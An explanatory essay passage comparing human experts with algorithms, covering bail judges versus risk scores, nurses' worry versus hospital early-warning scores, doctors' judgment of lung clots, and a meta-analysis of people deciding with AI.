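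This is the selective labels problem, and assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail doesn't solve it. When Angelova and colleagues tried both assumptions with 62 bail judges, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

The way courts assign cases partly solves this problem. In many courts, cases go to whichever judge is on duty, so over thousands of cases, strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of defendants. A lenient judge releases many people like those a strict judge jails, and her records show how such people behave once released.

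### Strict and lenient judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this approach in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2018), with records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law allowed judges to consider. The algorithm combined many small decision trees and used facts available to the judges, such as the current charge and past arrests. They then tested it on defendants whose cases were not in the training data.

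The algorithm predicted that 62.6 percent of the riskiest 1 percent of defendants would fail to appear if released. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. This is slightly below the prediction, perhaps because the judges picked out slightly safer people or because the algorithm overestimates the highest risks.

The judges might have known this and released them anyway, because they thought a missed court date was less bad than jail. But if judges differed only in how much risk they would accept, a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, plus the riskiest of those the lenient judge releases. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group jailed more defendants than the most lenient group did. It could have drawn all the additional ones from the 12 percent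 of defendants with the highest predicted risk, but only a third came from there.

The next table compares the stricter judges with the most lenient group. It also shows what would have happened if the stricter judges had chosen their additional detainees in order of predicted risk.

| How the additional detainees are chosen | Increase in share jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| By the stricter judges | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
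| By predicted risk, for the same fall in missed dates | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| By predicted risk, for the same increase in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

In this comparison, the algorithm chooses only from defendants whom the lenient judges released, so their outcomes are known and no one has to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm ranks all the defendants again and a court releases those with the lowest predicted risk. In the simulation, the court could reduce missed court dates by about 25 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 42 percent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The simulation releases some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their behavior from that of released defendants with similar records. If judges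 jailed people for good reasons missing from those records, the estimates are too optimistic. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons, and in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties across the country. The simulation is useful for estimating how much might be gained, but the table is firmer evidence that the judges ranked defendants badly.

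### A model that imitates the judges

The researchers also trained a second algorithm to predict whether judges would release defendants, rather than what defendants would do if released. They then simulated a court that releases defendants in order of the algorithm's predicted probability that a judge would release them, highest first. Robyn Dawes called this method "judgmental bootstrapping" in 1971.

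A model that imitates judges contains no independent information about who returns to court. It only applies the judges' usual preferences to what is in the record. If judges departed from those preferences because they had private information, their decisions should have been better than the model's. Instead, the model's decisions were much better.

A model that imitates judges' release decisions can make better decisions than the judges do. Suppose 100 defendants belong to a group in which 10 percent would miss court, and another 100 to a group in which 40 percent would. The judges release 80 of the first group and 60 of the second, and their choices within each group are unrelated to risk. Eight of the 80 and 24 of the 60 miss court, 32 in all. The model learns that judges release people in the first group more often. To release the same 140 people in total, it releases all 100 from the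 first group and only 40 from the second, and 10 + 16 = 26 miss court. The model does better because it consistently favors the safer group, which it identified from the judges' own decisions.

Now suppose the judges can see who is likely to miss court. Of the people they release, 5 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second miss court, so 4 + 15 = 19 people do, and the judges do better than their imitation. The New York result therefore suggests that, on balance, the unrecorded factors that swayed judges made their decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a judge's mood and a defendant's appearance as possible examples.

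"On balance" matters because a judge may have some private information along with a larger amount of noise. Some of the imitation's advantage may also come from learning from many judges, which averages out their differences as well as each judge's own inconsistency.

In a later, more cautious paper, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is a minimum, so it doesn't show that the other 80 percent predict well.

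### Judges who already have a score

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who saw a risk score and a recommendation and could override them, whereas the New York study tests whether an algorithm could rank defendants better than judges do. Their data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. A points system rated each defendant's risks of missing court and of being arrested again on scales from 1 to 6. It recommended jail for 16 percent of defendants. Judges released 54 percent of these defendants and jailed 12 percent of those the algorithm would have released.

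To set aside disagreements about how many people to jail, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

effect of her overrides = her misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at her release rate

Misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest, and the rates are shares of the defendants released. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the effect is her misconduct rate minus the rate under a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but wants to release more people has an effect of zero. A negative effect means the judge ranks defendants better than the algorithm does.

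The algorithm would release some people whom the judge jailed, so the misconduct rate among the people it would release is partly unknown. The researchers estimated it from differences between judges. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cutoff, one judge releases 80 percent, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another judge releases 90 percent, and 13 percent of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points, extended to a judge who releases everyone, gives 14 percent, which is the estimate for the rule that releases everyone below the cutoff. Many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the researchers usually didn't have to extend the line far.

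The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen whom to override by flipping a coin. Noise alone would make a judge do about as well as the coin flip, so these judges were probably also giving weight to misleading facts. Angelova and colleagues reported these figures in their 2023 working paper, and they report the same 90 and 10 percent in the version published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2025.

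The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests. This makes it less likely that the judges were just focusing on one kind of misconduct. Judges may also have aims besides preventing misconduct, although the law in this city required them to consider only that.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges released about as many people as the others and had similar politics and years of experience. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar scores. The one notable difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

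Angelova and colleagues used the recorded data to build models that imitated the better judges and the rest. The better judges outperformed the models of them, while the rest did worse than theirs. The New York result was an average, so it could have hidden some judges with useful private information. In the mid-Atlantic city, the same kinds of unrecorded facts seem to have helped a few judges and misled most.

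The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little about misconduct, and too little to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers noted in about 10 percent of cases, such as a threat to a witness, which predicted more. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they also jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct. When the researchers asked judges what mattered in setting money bail, the weaker judges gave more importance than the better ones to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

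Judges in this court generally made their decisions from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted less than five minutes, and rarely included a prosecutor. Much of their "private information", meaning what they knew beyond the score, was therefore already on paper, where an algorithm could use it too. The study provides little evidence about judges who can question a defendant or hear both lawyers at length.

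Some of the better judges' success may come from treatment rather than prediction. They were much more likely to order drug treatment or mental health counseling as a condition of release. If treatment prevents misconduct, the defendants they released would do better even if these judges were no better at choosing whom to release. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, has a similar problem. When officers chose closer supervision than the algorithm recommended, 55 percent of the parolees were arrested again within three years, compared with 62 percent when officers followed the algorithm. The officers may have noticed something the algorithm missed, but closer supervision may also have prevented crimes.

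### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the studies in New York and the mid-Atlantic city. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 cases in which a judge either set cash bail or released the defendant on a signature. A random half of the case files included the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation. The numbers are in a preprint of the same study (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

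| Recommendation and decision | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Score for cash bail, judge for release | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Score for release, judge for cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Disagreement between the judge and the recommendation fell from about 30 to 25 percent when the judge saw the recommendation. The judge set cash bail in about 25 percent of cases either way, so seeing the recommendation mainly changed which defendants got cash bail.

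Random assignment makes it possible to compare errors in the two halves without knowing what everyone would have done, because the same number of defendants in each half would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that number is 75 out of 100. If the judge releases 60 of the 75 without the score, the other 15 get cash bail needlessly. If she releases 63 of them with the score, 12 do. Nobody knows that the true number is 75, but the court can count the 60 and the 63, and the difference is three whatever the true number is.

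The recommendation influenced the judge's decisions, but using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing her the score made no significant difference to false positives (cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble), false negatives (release followed by a new arrest) or total errors.

### How well would the score have done alone?

The trial had no group in which bail decisions followed the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well that would have worked. In the half of cases where the judge did not see the score, she released 195 people for whom it recommended cash bail, and their outcomes are known. She also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the score recommended release, and nobody knows what they would have done if she had released them without it.

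Under the assumption least favorable to the judge, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, so the judge made 89 needless cash bail decisions (false positives) that the score would have avoided. The score would still have made more false positives than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, which is very likely because only 25 percent of defendants in the trial had a new arrest. In a fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues confirmed that the score alone would have produced substantially more false positives. The difference in false negatives was generally not statistically significant.

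Total errors are harder to compare. Each of the 89 unknown cases is an error by either the judge or the score, so the difference between their error totals could vary by 178 in 943 cases, or 19 percentage points. The researchers narrow this range using defendants' characteristics and results from the other half of the trial.

The comparison also depends on a loss ratio, the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. A ratio of 1 means that one needless cash bail is as bad as one new arrest. For new arrests, the judge alone was reliably better than the score alone only at ratios of at least 1.78. Below that, the results were inconclusive. The score alone was not reliably better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The paper's general statement that the score classifies worse is therefore stronger than its result for new arrests at a ratio of 1. However, the preprint reports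 that the score made significantly more total errors for missed court dates and new violent arrests.

The researchers also gave the same recorded facts to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It was harsher than the judge and would have produced substantially more false positives. The model dates from 2024 and received only the inputs to the score, so this result provides little evidence about what a current AI system could do with a full case file.

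All these results come from interim data on about 40 percent of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the threshold for cash bail. In Dane County, following the score would have meant cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in about 25 percent. A harsher rule will almost always produce more false positives, even if it ranks people well by risk.

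A score sorts 100 hypothetical defendants into three groups by their risk of a new arrest: 20 at 60 percent, 20 at 30 percent, and 60 at 10 percent. The score recommends detaining the first two groups. The judge detains half of each of those two groups, choosing them without any private information.

| Who decides | Detained | False positives | False negatives | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
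| Judge | 20 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Score at its own threshold | 40 | 22 | 6 | 28 |
| Score at the judge's detention rate | 20 | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The same score makes more errors than the judge when it uses its own threshold, but fewer than that same judge when its threshold is set to match the judge's release rate. The preprint reports the first result for Dane County, and Angelova and colleagues made the second kind of comparison.

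Detaining someone with a 30 percent risk is a false positive 70 percent of the time. If both kinds of error count equally, detention reduces total errors only for people who are more likely than not to get into trouble. Few defendants are, so equal weighting favors leniency, and the judge has a lower total loss than the score. If a false negative counts double, the score does better, with a total loss of 34 at its own threshold compared with 41 for the judge.

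The Dane County result is still useful to a court thinking of applying the recommendations as they stand, because it shows that the court would impose more needless cash bail. But it doesn't show that the judge is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Testing that would require raising the score's threshold until it recommended cash bail as often as the judge set it. This mismatch in rates was a smaller problem in the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm recommended jail for 16 percent of defendants and the judges jailed 17 percent.

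The quality of the algorithm may also matter, though probably less than one might expect. New York's algorithm was a rich model trained on hundreds of thousands of cases, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine facts. But the mid-Atlantic city's points system predicted misconduct nearly as well as the type of model used in New York. The city did have the advantage of building and testing its system on its own defendants, whereas several states share the Public Safety Assessment.

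The studies also define decisions differently. In the mid-Atlantic data, a defendant who couldn't pay his bail counted as jailed, so a judge who assessed a defendant's risk correctly could still make a mistake by misjudging what he could afford. The Dane County study counted the decision to set cash bail, whether or not the defendant paid it.

Finally, skill varies between judges. The average for 62 judges can be poor even though about six are excellent, and a single county could easily have a judge who is better or worse than most.

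### Who should be allowed to override?

If a tenth of judges improve on the algorithm, a court might let only those judges override it. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that judges' overrides do worse than the algorithm by 2.4 points on average, that 10 percent of judges do better than it, and that the true effects follow a normal curve, as the researchers' method assumes. The best tenth of judges would then beat the algorithm by about 0.9 points on average, and the rest would do worse than it by about 2.8.

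Stopping all overrides would reduce misconduct by 2.4 points. Letting the best tenth of judges continue overriding would reduce it by less than another 0.1 points, since they hear only about a tenth of the cases. Nearly all the gain in accuracy comes from stopping the other judges' overrides. The skilled judges would add more if they heard more cases or if the court could teach their methods to others.

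The court would also have to know which judges improve on the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to evaluate individual judges. The average judge in their data had about 610 cases and released about 510 defendants. At a misconduct rate of 16 percent, that judge's measured rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, even if the algorithm's rate is known exactly. A judge who was no better than the algorithm would often look a point or two better by chance.

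Because most judges do worse than the algorithm, a good record is more likely to be due to luck than it seems. Under the same assumptions, a judge whose record is 1 point better than the algorithm's is probably still about half a point worse than the algorithm. Her record would have to be about 1.8 points better before the best estimate would be that she improves on the algorithm. Halving the standard error would take four times as many cases, or more than 13 years at the average judge's pace.

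A judge's track record is a better guide to their skill than their background. The link with law enforcement comes from 62 judges in one city, and many former police officers or prosecutors may judge risk well. Years of experience did not distinguish the better judges from the others, though courts might rely on it.

Selecting cases rather than judges has achieved little so far. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the algorithm's recommendation. Their rule would show it only for defendants with fairly high risk scores for both missing court and being arrested again, as well as a warning flag for violence. It reduced total errors by 1 percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

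Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider only the most relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, such as how much money bail a defendant can afford. A court could also ask judges to record a risk estimate for every defendant, including those in colleagues' cases. It could then check the estimates for everyone released by any judge, to measure each judge's skill on many more cases than her own. The outcomes of jailed defendants would still be missing, but more lenient colleagues would have released some of the people a strict judge rated as dangerous, so the court could check those ratings.

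## Do nurses and doctors notice danger that warning scores miss?

Hospital nurses are better placed to notice danger and learn from experience than the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. Those judges usually decided from a written report, and no judge learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A nurse looks after the same few patients for a whole shift, sees them move, speak and breathe, and often finds out within a day whether her worry was justified. If professionals have useful private information, a hospital ward is a likely place to find it. Many hospitals score their patients several times a day, so researchers can compare the nurse's view with an algorithm's.

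### How a warning score works

An early-warning score turns routine measurements into points so that staff can spot patients who are getting worse before they need intensive care or their hearts stop. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), from Britain's Royal College of Physicians, uses seven measurements. Each gets 0 points if normal and up to 3 if abnormal. The next table shows the scores for a hypothetical patient the day after abdominal surgery.

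| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 20 | 0 |
| Oxygen in the blood | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | none | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 4 |

The total can range from 0 to 20. According to *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score*, it determines how often staff must measure the patient and what else they must do. A total of 5 normally calls for an urgent review, so this patient is one point short. If the nurse had counted 21 breaths instead of 20, the patient would have had 6 points. Any pulse from 91 to 110 gets 1 point, so differences within that range don't change the total.

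Suppose a patient has a warning score of 4, his nurse sees that he has turned gray and cannot get comfortable, and he tells her that something is badly wrong. None of this changes his score. The score does not include earlier readings, so it would be 4 whether his pulse was 60 or 96 the day before. The current version of the score, NEWS2, also leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*. A patient can have a heart attack with a score below 5, according to *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*.

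Under the NEWS guideline, if a professional is concerned enough to want more care for a patient, that concern should always override the score. Many hospitals also let nurses call the rapid response team, staff with experience in critical care, just because they are worried about a patient.

### What worried nurses notice

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what makes nurses worry. They reduced 170 descriptions to 37 signs and then to ten indicators:

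- changes in breathing
- changes in circulation, such as cold or clammy skin
- shivering or fever
- confusion or drowsiness
- agitation
- new or increasing pain
- failure to recover as expected
- the patient saying that he feels unwell
- the nurse's impression that he looks or behaves differently
- a conviction that something is wrong, without a reason

Eleven of the 13 studies based on nurses' own accounts included the last indicator, but none of the five studies that analyzed actual calls to rapid response teams did. Nurses may need a concrete sign before they call, or they may think of one when they have to give a reason.

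Several of the indicators overlap with the measurements in NEWS. Most of the studies that mentioned vital signs, such as pulse, breathing and blood pressure, reported that nurses worried about small changes in them. A nurse could therefore add something to a points score using only the recorded measurements. For example, she might worry when a patient's pulse rises from 91 to 110, which doesn't change the points NEWS gives for pulse.

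Douw's group made nine of the indicators into a checklist, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score, or DENWIS. Nurses on three surgical wards of a university hospital completed it once per shift and whenever they felt worried. Of 3,522 patients, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. The AUC was 0.81 for worry alone, 0.85 for the checklist and 0.86 for a score based on vital signs. Combining the checklist with the vital-signs score raised the AUC to 0.91, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs fell from 14 to 9 percent.

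Nurses also worried about some patients whose vital signs were normal. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) covers a year of records from three surgical wards. Nurses expressed worry in 605 of the 18,727 cases in which a set of measurements was normal. They called the doctor 62 times, and more than half of the calls led to a necessary intervention. The patients who needed intervention had problems that normal readings did not reveal. However, nurses called about only a tenth of their worries, probably the more alarming cases.

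### How well worry predicts

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards to give every patient a score, called the Worry Factor, at the start of a shift and again if their view changed. A score of 0 or 1 meant that the patient was not deteriorating, and 2 to 4 meant increasing worry that the patient was deteriorating. The data cover 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts.

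On an average day, 0.15 percent of patients deteriorated enough to go to intensive care. After a worry score of 3 or 4, the risk was 2.6 percent, and after a 4 it was 5.8 percent. For transfers within 24 hours, the worry score's AUC was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the scores. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that most published warning scores do worse, but those scores were tested on different patients. The researchers did not test whether adding worry to a warning score improved its predictions.

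Late warnings may also partly explain the high AUC. If a nurse raised her score to 4 as a patient collapsed, and he reached intensive care an hour later, her score would count as a correct prediction but would have given the doctors little extra time.

Most of the patients who worried nurses never went to intensive care, so the researchers checked whether the worry had been reasonable. Three reviewers, who did not know the nurse's score, examined 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected serious deterioration. At least two reviewers agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77 percent. They reviewed only cases that nurses had flagged, so this figure doesn't measure how often nurses missed a deteriorating patient who later recovered on the ward.

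In 611 patient-shifts, a senior nurse also scored the patient separately. The two nurses agreed 93 percent of the time about whether the patient was deteriorating. Agreement that high could arise by chance, because nurses gave only about 2 percent of patients a score of 2 or more at the start of a shift. If the patients with two scores were typical, two nurses who each picked 2 percent of patients at random would have agreed about 96 percent of the time.

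*Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024), a smaller Belgian study, compared NEWS with nurses' ratings of nine signs, including a staring gaze and changed skin color. Ten of the 313 patients died, needed an urgent resuscitation call or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The nurses' scale flagged 31 patients, including nine of the ten, while NEWS flagged 11, including three of the ten. About the same share of alarms was correct for both, so the nurses did not catch more patients merely by raising more false alarms. But with only ten such patients, two or three different outcomes would have changed this comparison.

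### When worry changes the outcome

When a Mayo nurse's worry score for a patient rose to 2 or more during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other senior clinician at least 93 percent of the time. The clinician came to the bedside in 29 percent of cases after a score of 2 and 43 percent after a score of 4.

A doctor's response to a nurse's worry can make the worry look like a better or worse predictor than it is. If the doctor gives antibiotics in time, the patient stays on the ward and the worry counts as a false alarm. If the doctor moves him to intensive care because the nurse is worried, the worry counts as a correct prediction, even if he would have recovered anyway. Calls to the rapid response team are especially poor evidence, because the nurse may make the call herself. At the Mayo Clinic, 63 percent of scores of 4 led to such a call within 24 hours. Unexpected deaths are better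 evidence of accuracy, since worry cannot directly cause them, but they are too rare for most studies to use alone.

Reviewers confirmed 79 percent of the deteriorations suspected by nurses with at least a year's experience, compared with 68 percent for less experienced nurses. The earlier comparisons of clinicians with formulas, by contrast, found little benefit from experience. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suggest that nurses can learn to recognize patterns because they watch patients closely and soon see what happens to them, conditions that many of the professionals in those comparisons lacked.

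### Clinicians against machine-learned models

NEWS is a weak comparison in some ways, because a computer can use many more measurements and weight them by past outcomes. Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, trained a neural network on 22,361 stays at a Toronto hospital. Its inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, age and earlier time in intensive care. In 2019, a research assistant asked nurses and doctors each weekday which of their patients were likely to die or need intensive care before leaving the hospital. The hospital was not using a warning system, so the clinicians made their 3,374 predictions without help from an algorithm.

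The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a forecaster catches most deteriorating patients and raises few false alarms. Clinicians scored 0.33, the neural network 0.32 and NEWS 0.12. The network was better at predicting intensive care admission, but not at predicting death. Nurses scored 0.27, below trainee doctors (0.38) and senior doctors (0.37). The forecasts covered the rest of the hospital stay, which may have favored doctors, who know the treatment plan and help decide who goes to intensive care.

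Clinicians and the network usually flagged different patients as high risk. They agreed on only 11 of the about 88 patients whom at least one of them flagged.

| Who considered the patient high risk | Share who died or went to intensive care |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Only the network | 35% |
| Only the clinician | 27% |
| Neither | 4% |

If the hospital acted whenever either the clinicians or the network raised an alarm, it would catch 49 percent of the patients who deteriorated, 16 percentage points more than the clinicians alone and 24 more than the network alone. One alarm in three would still be right, which meets the hospital staff's limit of two false alarms for each true one.

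Patients whom only the clinician flagged were about seven times as likely to deteriorate as those whom neither the clinician nor the network flagged. The clinicians clearly knew something that the network's yes-or-no alarm did not convey. But some of these patients may have had predicted risks just below the alarm threshold, and a lower threshold would have caught them without a clinician. To find out whether clinicians noticed danger that the predicted risk missed, researchers would have to compare patients with the same predicted risk, as in the tests for private information.

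In *Data vs. Intuition*, a study of 14,265 patients, Edelson, Carey and colleagues found no benefit from adding nurses' judgment to eCART, a machine-learned score that uses 27 vital signs and laboratory values. When eCART rated a patient as high risk, the nurse recorded whether the patient was "stable/expected" or "managing instability". Of the patients labelled "managing instability", 12.1 percent deteriorated during their stay, compared with 7.0 percent of those labelled "stable/expected". But adding the nurse's label to eCART lowered its AUC for predicting deterioration within 24 hours from 0.78 to 0.75.

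This result is a reason not to assume that any record of a nurse's opinion will help, but it is weaker evidence that nurses know nothing that could improve eCART's predictions. The nurses labeled patients after the system had flagged them, and had only two labels to choose from. A nurse who was already treating an unstable patient may also have prevented the outcome that would have proved her right. The AUC probably fell because of how the researchers combined the label with the eCART score, since a rule that ignored the label would have kept the original AUC of 0.78.

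How much nurses add may also depend on the algorithm, because those who add a lot to one commercial AI system may add little to a better one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital visits. A version of eCART, an AI score, did best, but NEWS, which a nurse can add up by hand, beat both of the other AI scores. One of these, the Epic Deterioration Index, typically gave its high-risk warning an hour before the patient deteriorated, compared with 8 hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART.

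### Doctors and suspected lung clots

Doctors also form an overall impression of a patient, which they call gestalt. Researchers have compared it with formal rules for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Its symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, have many other causes, so doctors estimate how likely a clot is before deciding which tests to order.

According to the review *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism*, experienced doctors' overall impressions, or gestalt, were about as accurate as scoring rules in a few studies. The evidence for inexperienced doctors is less certain. In a 2013 study of 1,038 emergency patients by Andrea Penaloza and colleagues, doctors' gestalt had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score, the two most common rules. A scan often shows within hours whether a patient has an embolism,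 so doctors get quick feedback.

The Wells score is partly a human judgment. A patient gets 1.5 points for a pulse above 100, 1.5 for recent surgery or immobility, and 3 for signs of a clot in the leg. He gets another 3 if the doctor thinks any other diagnosis is less likely than an embolism, so this opinion counts as much as the leg signs and more than any other item. *A comparative analysis of the diagnostic performances of four clinical probability models* warns that relying on this opinion may make two doctors less likely to give the same patient the same score. It also means that when the Wells score ties with gestalt, the score already includes a doctor's opinion.

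*Advances in the diagnosis of acute pulmonary embolism* describes another rule, the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria. The doctor first uses her own judgment to decide whether her suspicion of a clot is low. If it is, she checks eight facts, including age, pulse and recent surgery. If all eight are reassuring, she can safely skip the tests for a clot.

### Turning nurses' habits into data

The Wells score requires doctors to enter their opinion, whereas a system called CONCERN infers a nurse's opinion from her record-keeping. When nurses worry about a patient, they check on him more often and write more about him. These entries are already in the hospital's computer, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* observes that colleagues rarely look at them.

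*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system works. The system uses the past 12 hours of records, including how often and when nurses measured vital signs and commented on them, how many notes they wrote and what the notes contained. It also counts medicines that nurses gave as needed or withheld. A statistical model trained on earlier patients estimates risk from these patterns. Doctors and nurses see the result as a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The designers set the thresholds so that 2 to 3 percent of patients would be red and 20 to 25 percent yellow.

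The system can detect worry without using the patient's pulse rate. In earlier tests, it was about as accurate as the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an older points score based on vital signs, but it gave its warnings 42 hours earlier.

Rossetti's team then ran a year-long randomized trial and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They assigned whole hospital units to CONCERN or usual care, rather than individual patients, because staff who move between patients could have carried its effects from one group to the other. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the trial covered 74 units in two health systems and about 60,000 admissions. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55 percent of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Stays were also 11.2 percent shorter.

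Patients in the CONCERN units were about 25 percent more likely to go to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The trial's plan had listed unexpected transfers among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce. But because the death rate was lower, the increase suggests that patients who needed intensive care got there sooner, or that doctors moved some whom they would otherwise have missed.

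Unlike the studies of worry, the trial isn't weakened if staff acted on the warnings, because its purpose was to see whether fewer patients died when staff could act on them. But only the units with CONCERN got training and a new display. Another warning system with equally good training and design might have saved some of the same patients, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' information.

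Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tried to isolate that information. They used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from hospitals across the United States to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. One model used MEWS, another used how often staff recorded observations, and a third used both.

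| Information used | Deteriorating patients caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 24% | 12% |
| Frequency of observations | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

Staff would face about seven false alarms for every true one using MEWS alone, compared with about three using both kinds of information. Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with nurses, because the researchers fitted new weights to the parts of MEWS in the combined model but used the standard points for MEWS alone. Nurses may also measure a patient more often because hospital rules require it when vital signs are poor, in which case the frequency of observations partly repeats what MEWS already contains.

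Other records of clinicians' concern could serve the same purpose. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on the content and frequency of pager messages between clinicians.

An algorithm can use information that only a nurse has, even if she could not explain what worried her. But a doctor who sees the algorithm's red icon and then hears that the nurse is worried may count the same concern twice.

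An algorithm of this kind also depends on nurses being free to decide when to check a patient. If sensors take every measurement automatically, the number of readings no longer reflects whether anyone is worried. If nurses check a patient more often because his icon has turned yellow, the system may count the extra checks as new evidence of danger. A direct question, like the one on the Mayo nurses' form, would still work with automatic sensors. It would also avoid the second problem if nurses answered before looking at the icon.

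## What happens when a person has the final word over a stronger AI?

On the Toronto wards, clinicians and the neural network predicted about equally well, so there was little reason to let either overrule the other. In many other tasks, the AI is clearly more accurate than the person using it, but the person still makes the final decision. Experiments that compare the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI can show how much this arrangement improves or worsens decisions.

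### What 106 experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments of this kind, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested several versions of a task or an AI, giving 370 comparisons in all. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

To average such different tests, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone and 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, people with AI would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better partner.

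The average combines two opposite results. When people were stronger than the AI, working with it raised their performance 0.46 standard deviations above what they achieved alone. When the AI was stronger, the pair performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, which varied the task but kept the type of participants, the screen layout and the AI's accuracy the same.

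| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On balance, people's changes to the AI's answers lowered accuracy by four percentage points on hotel reviews but raised it by 17 points on birds.

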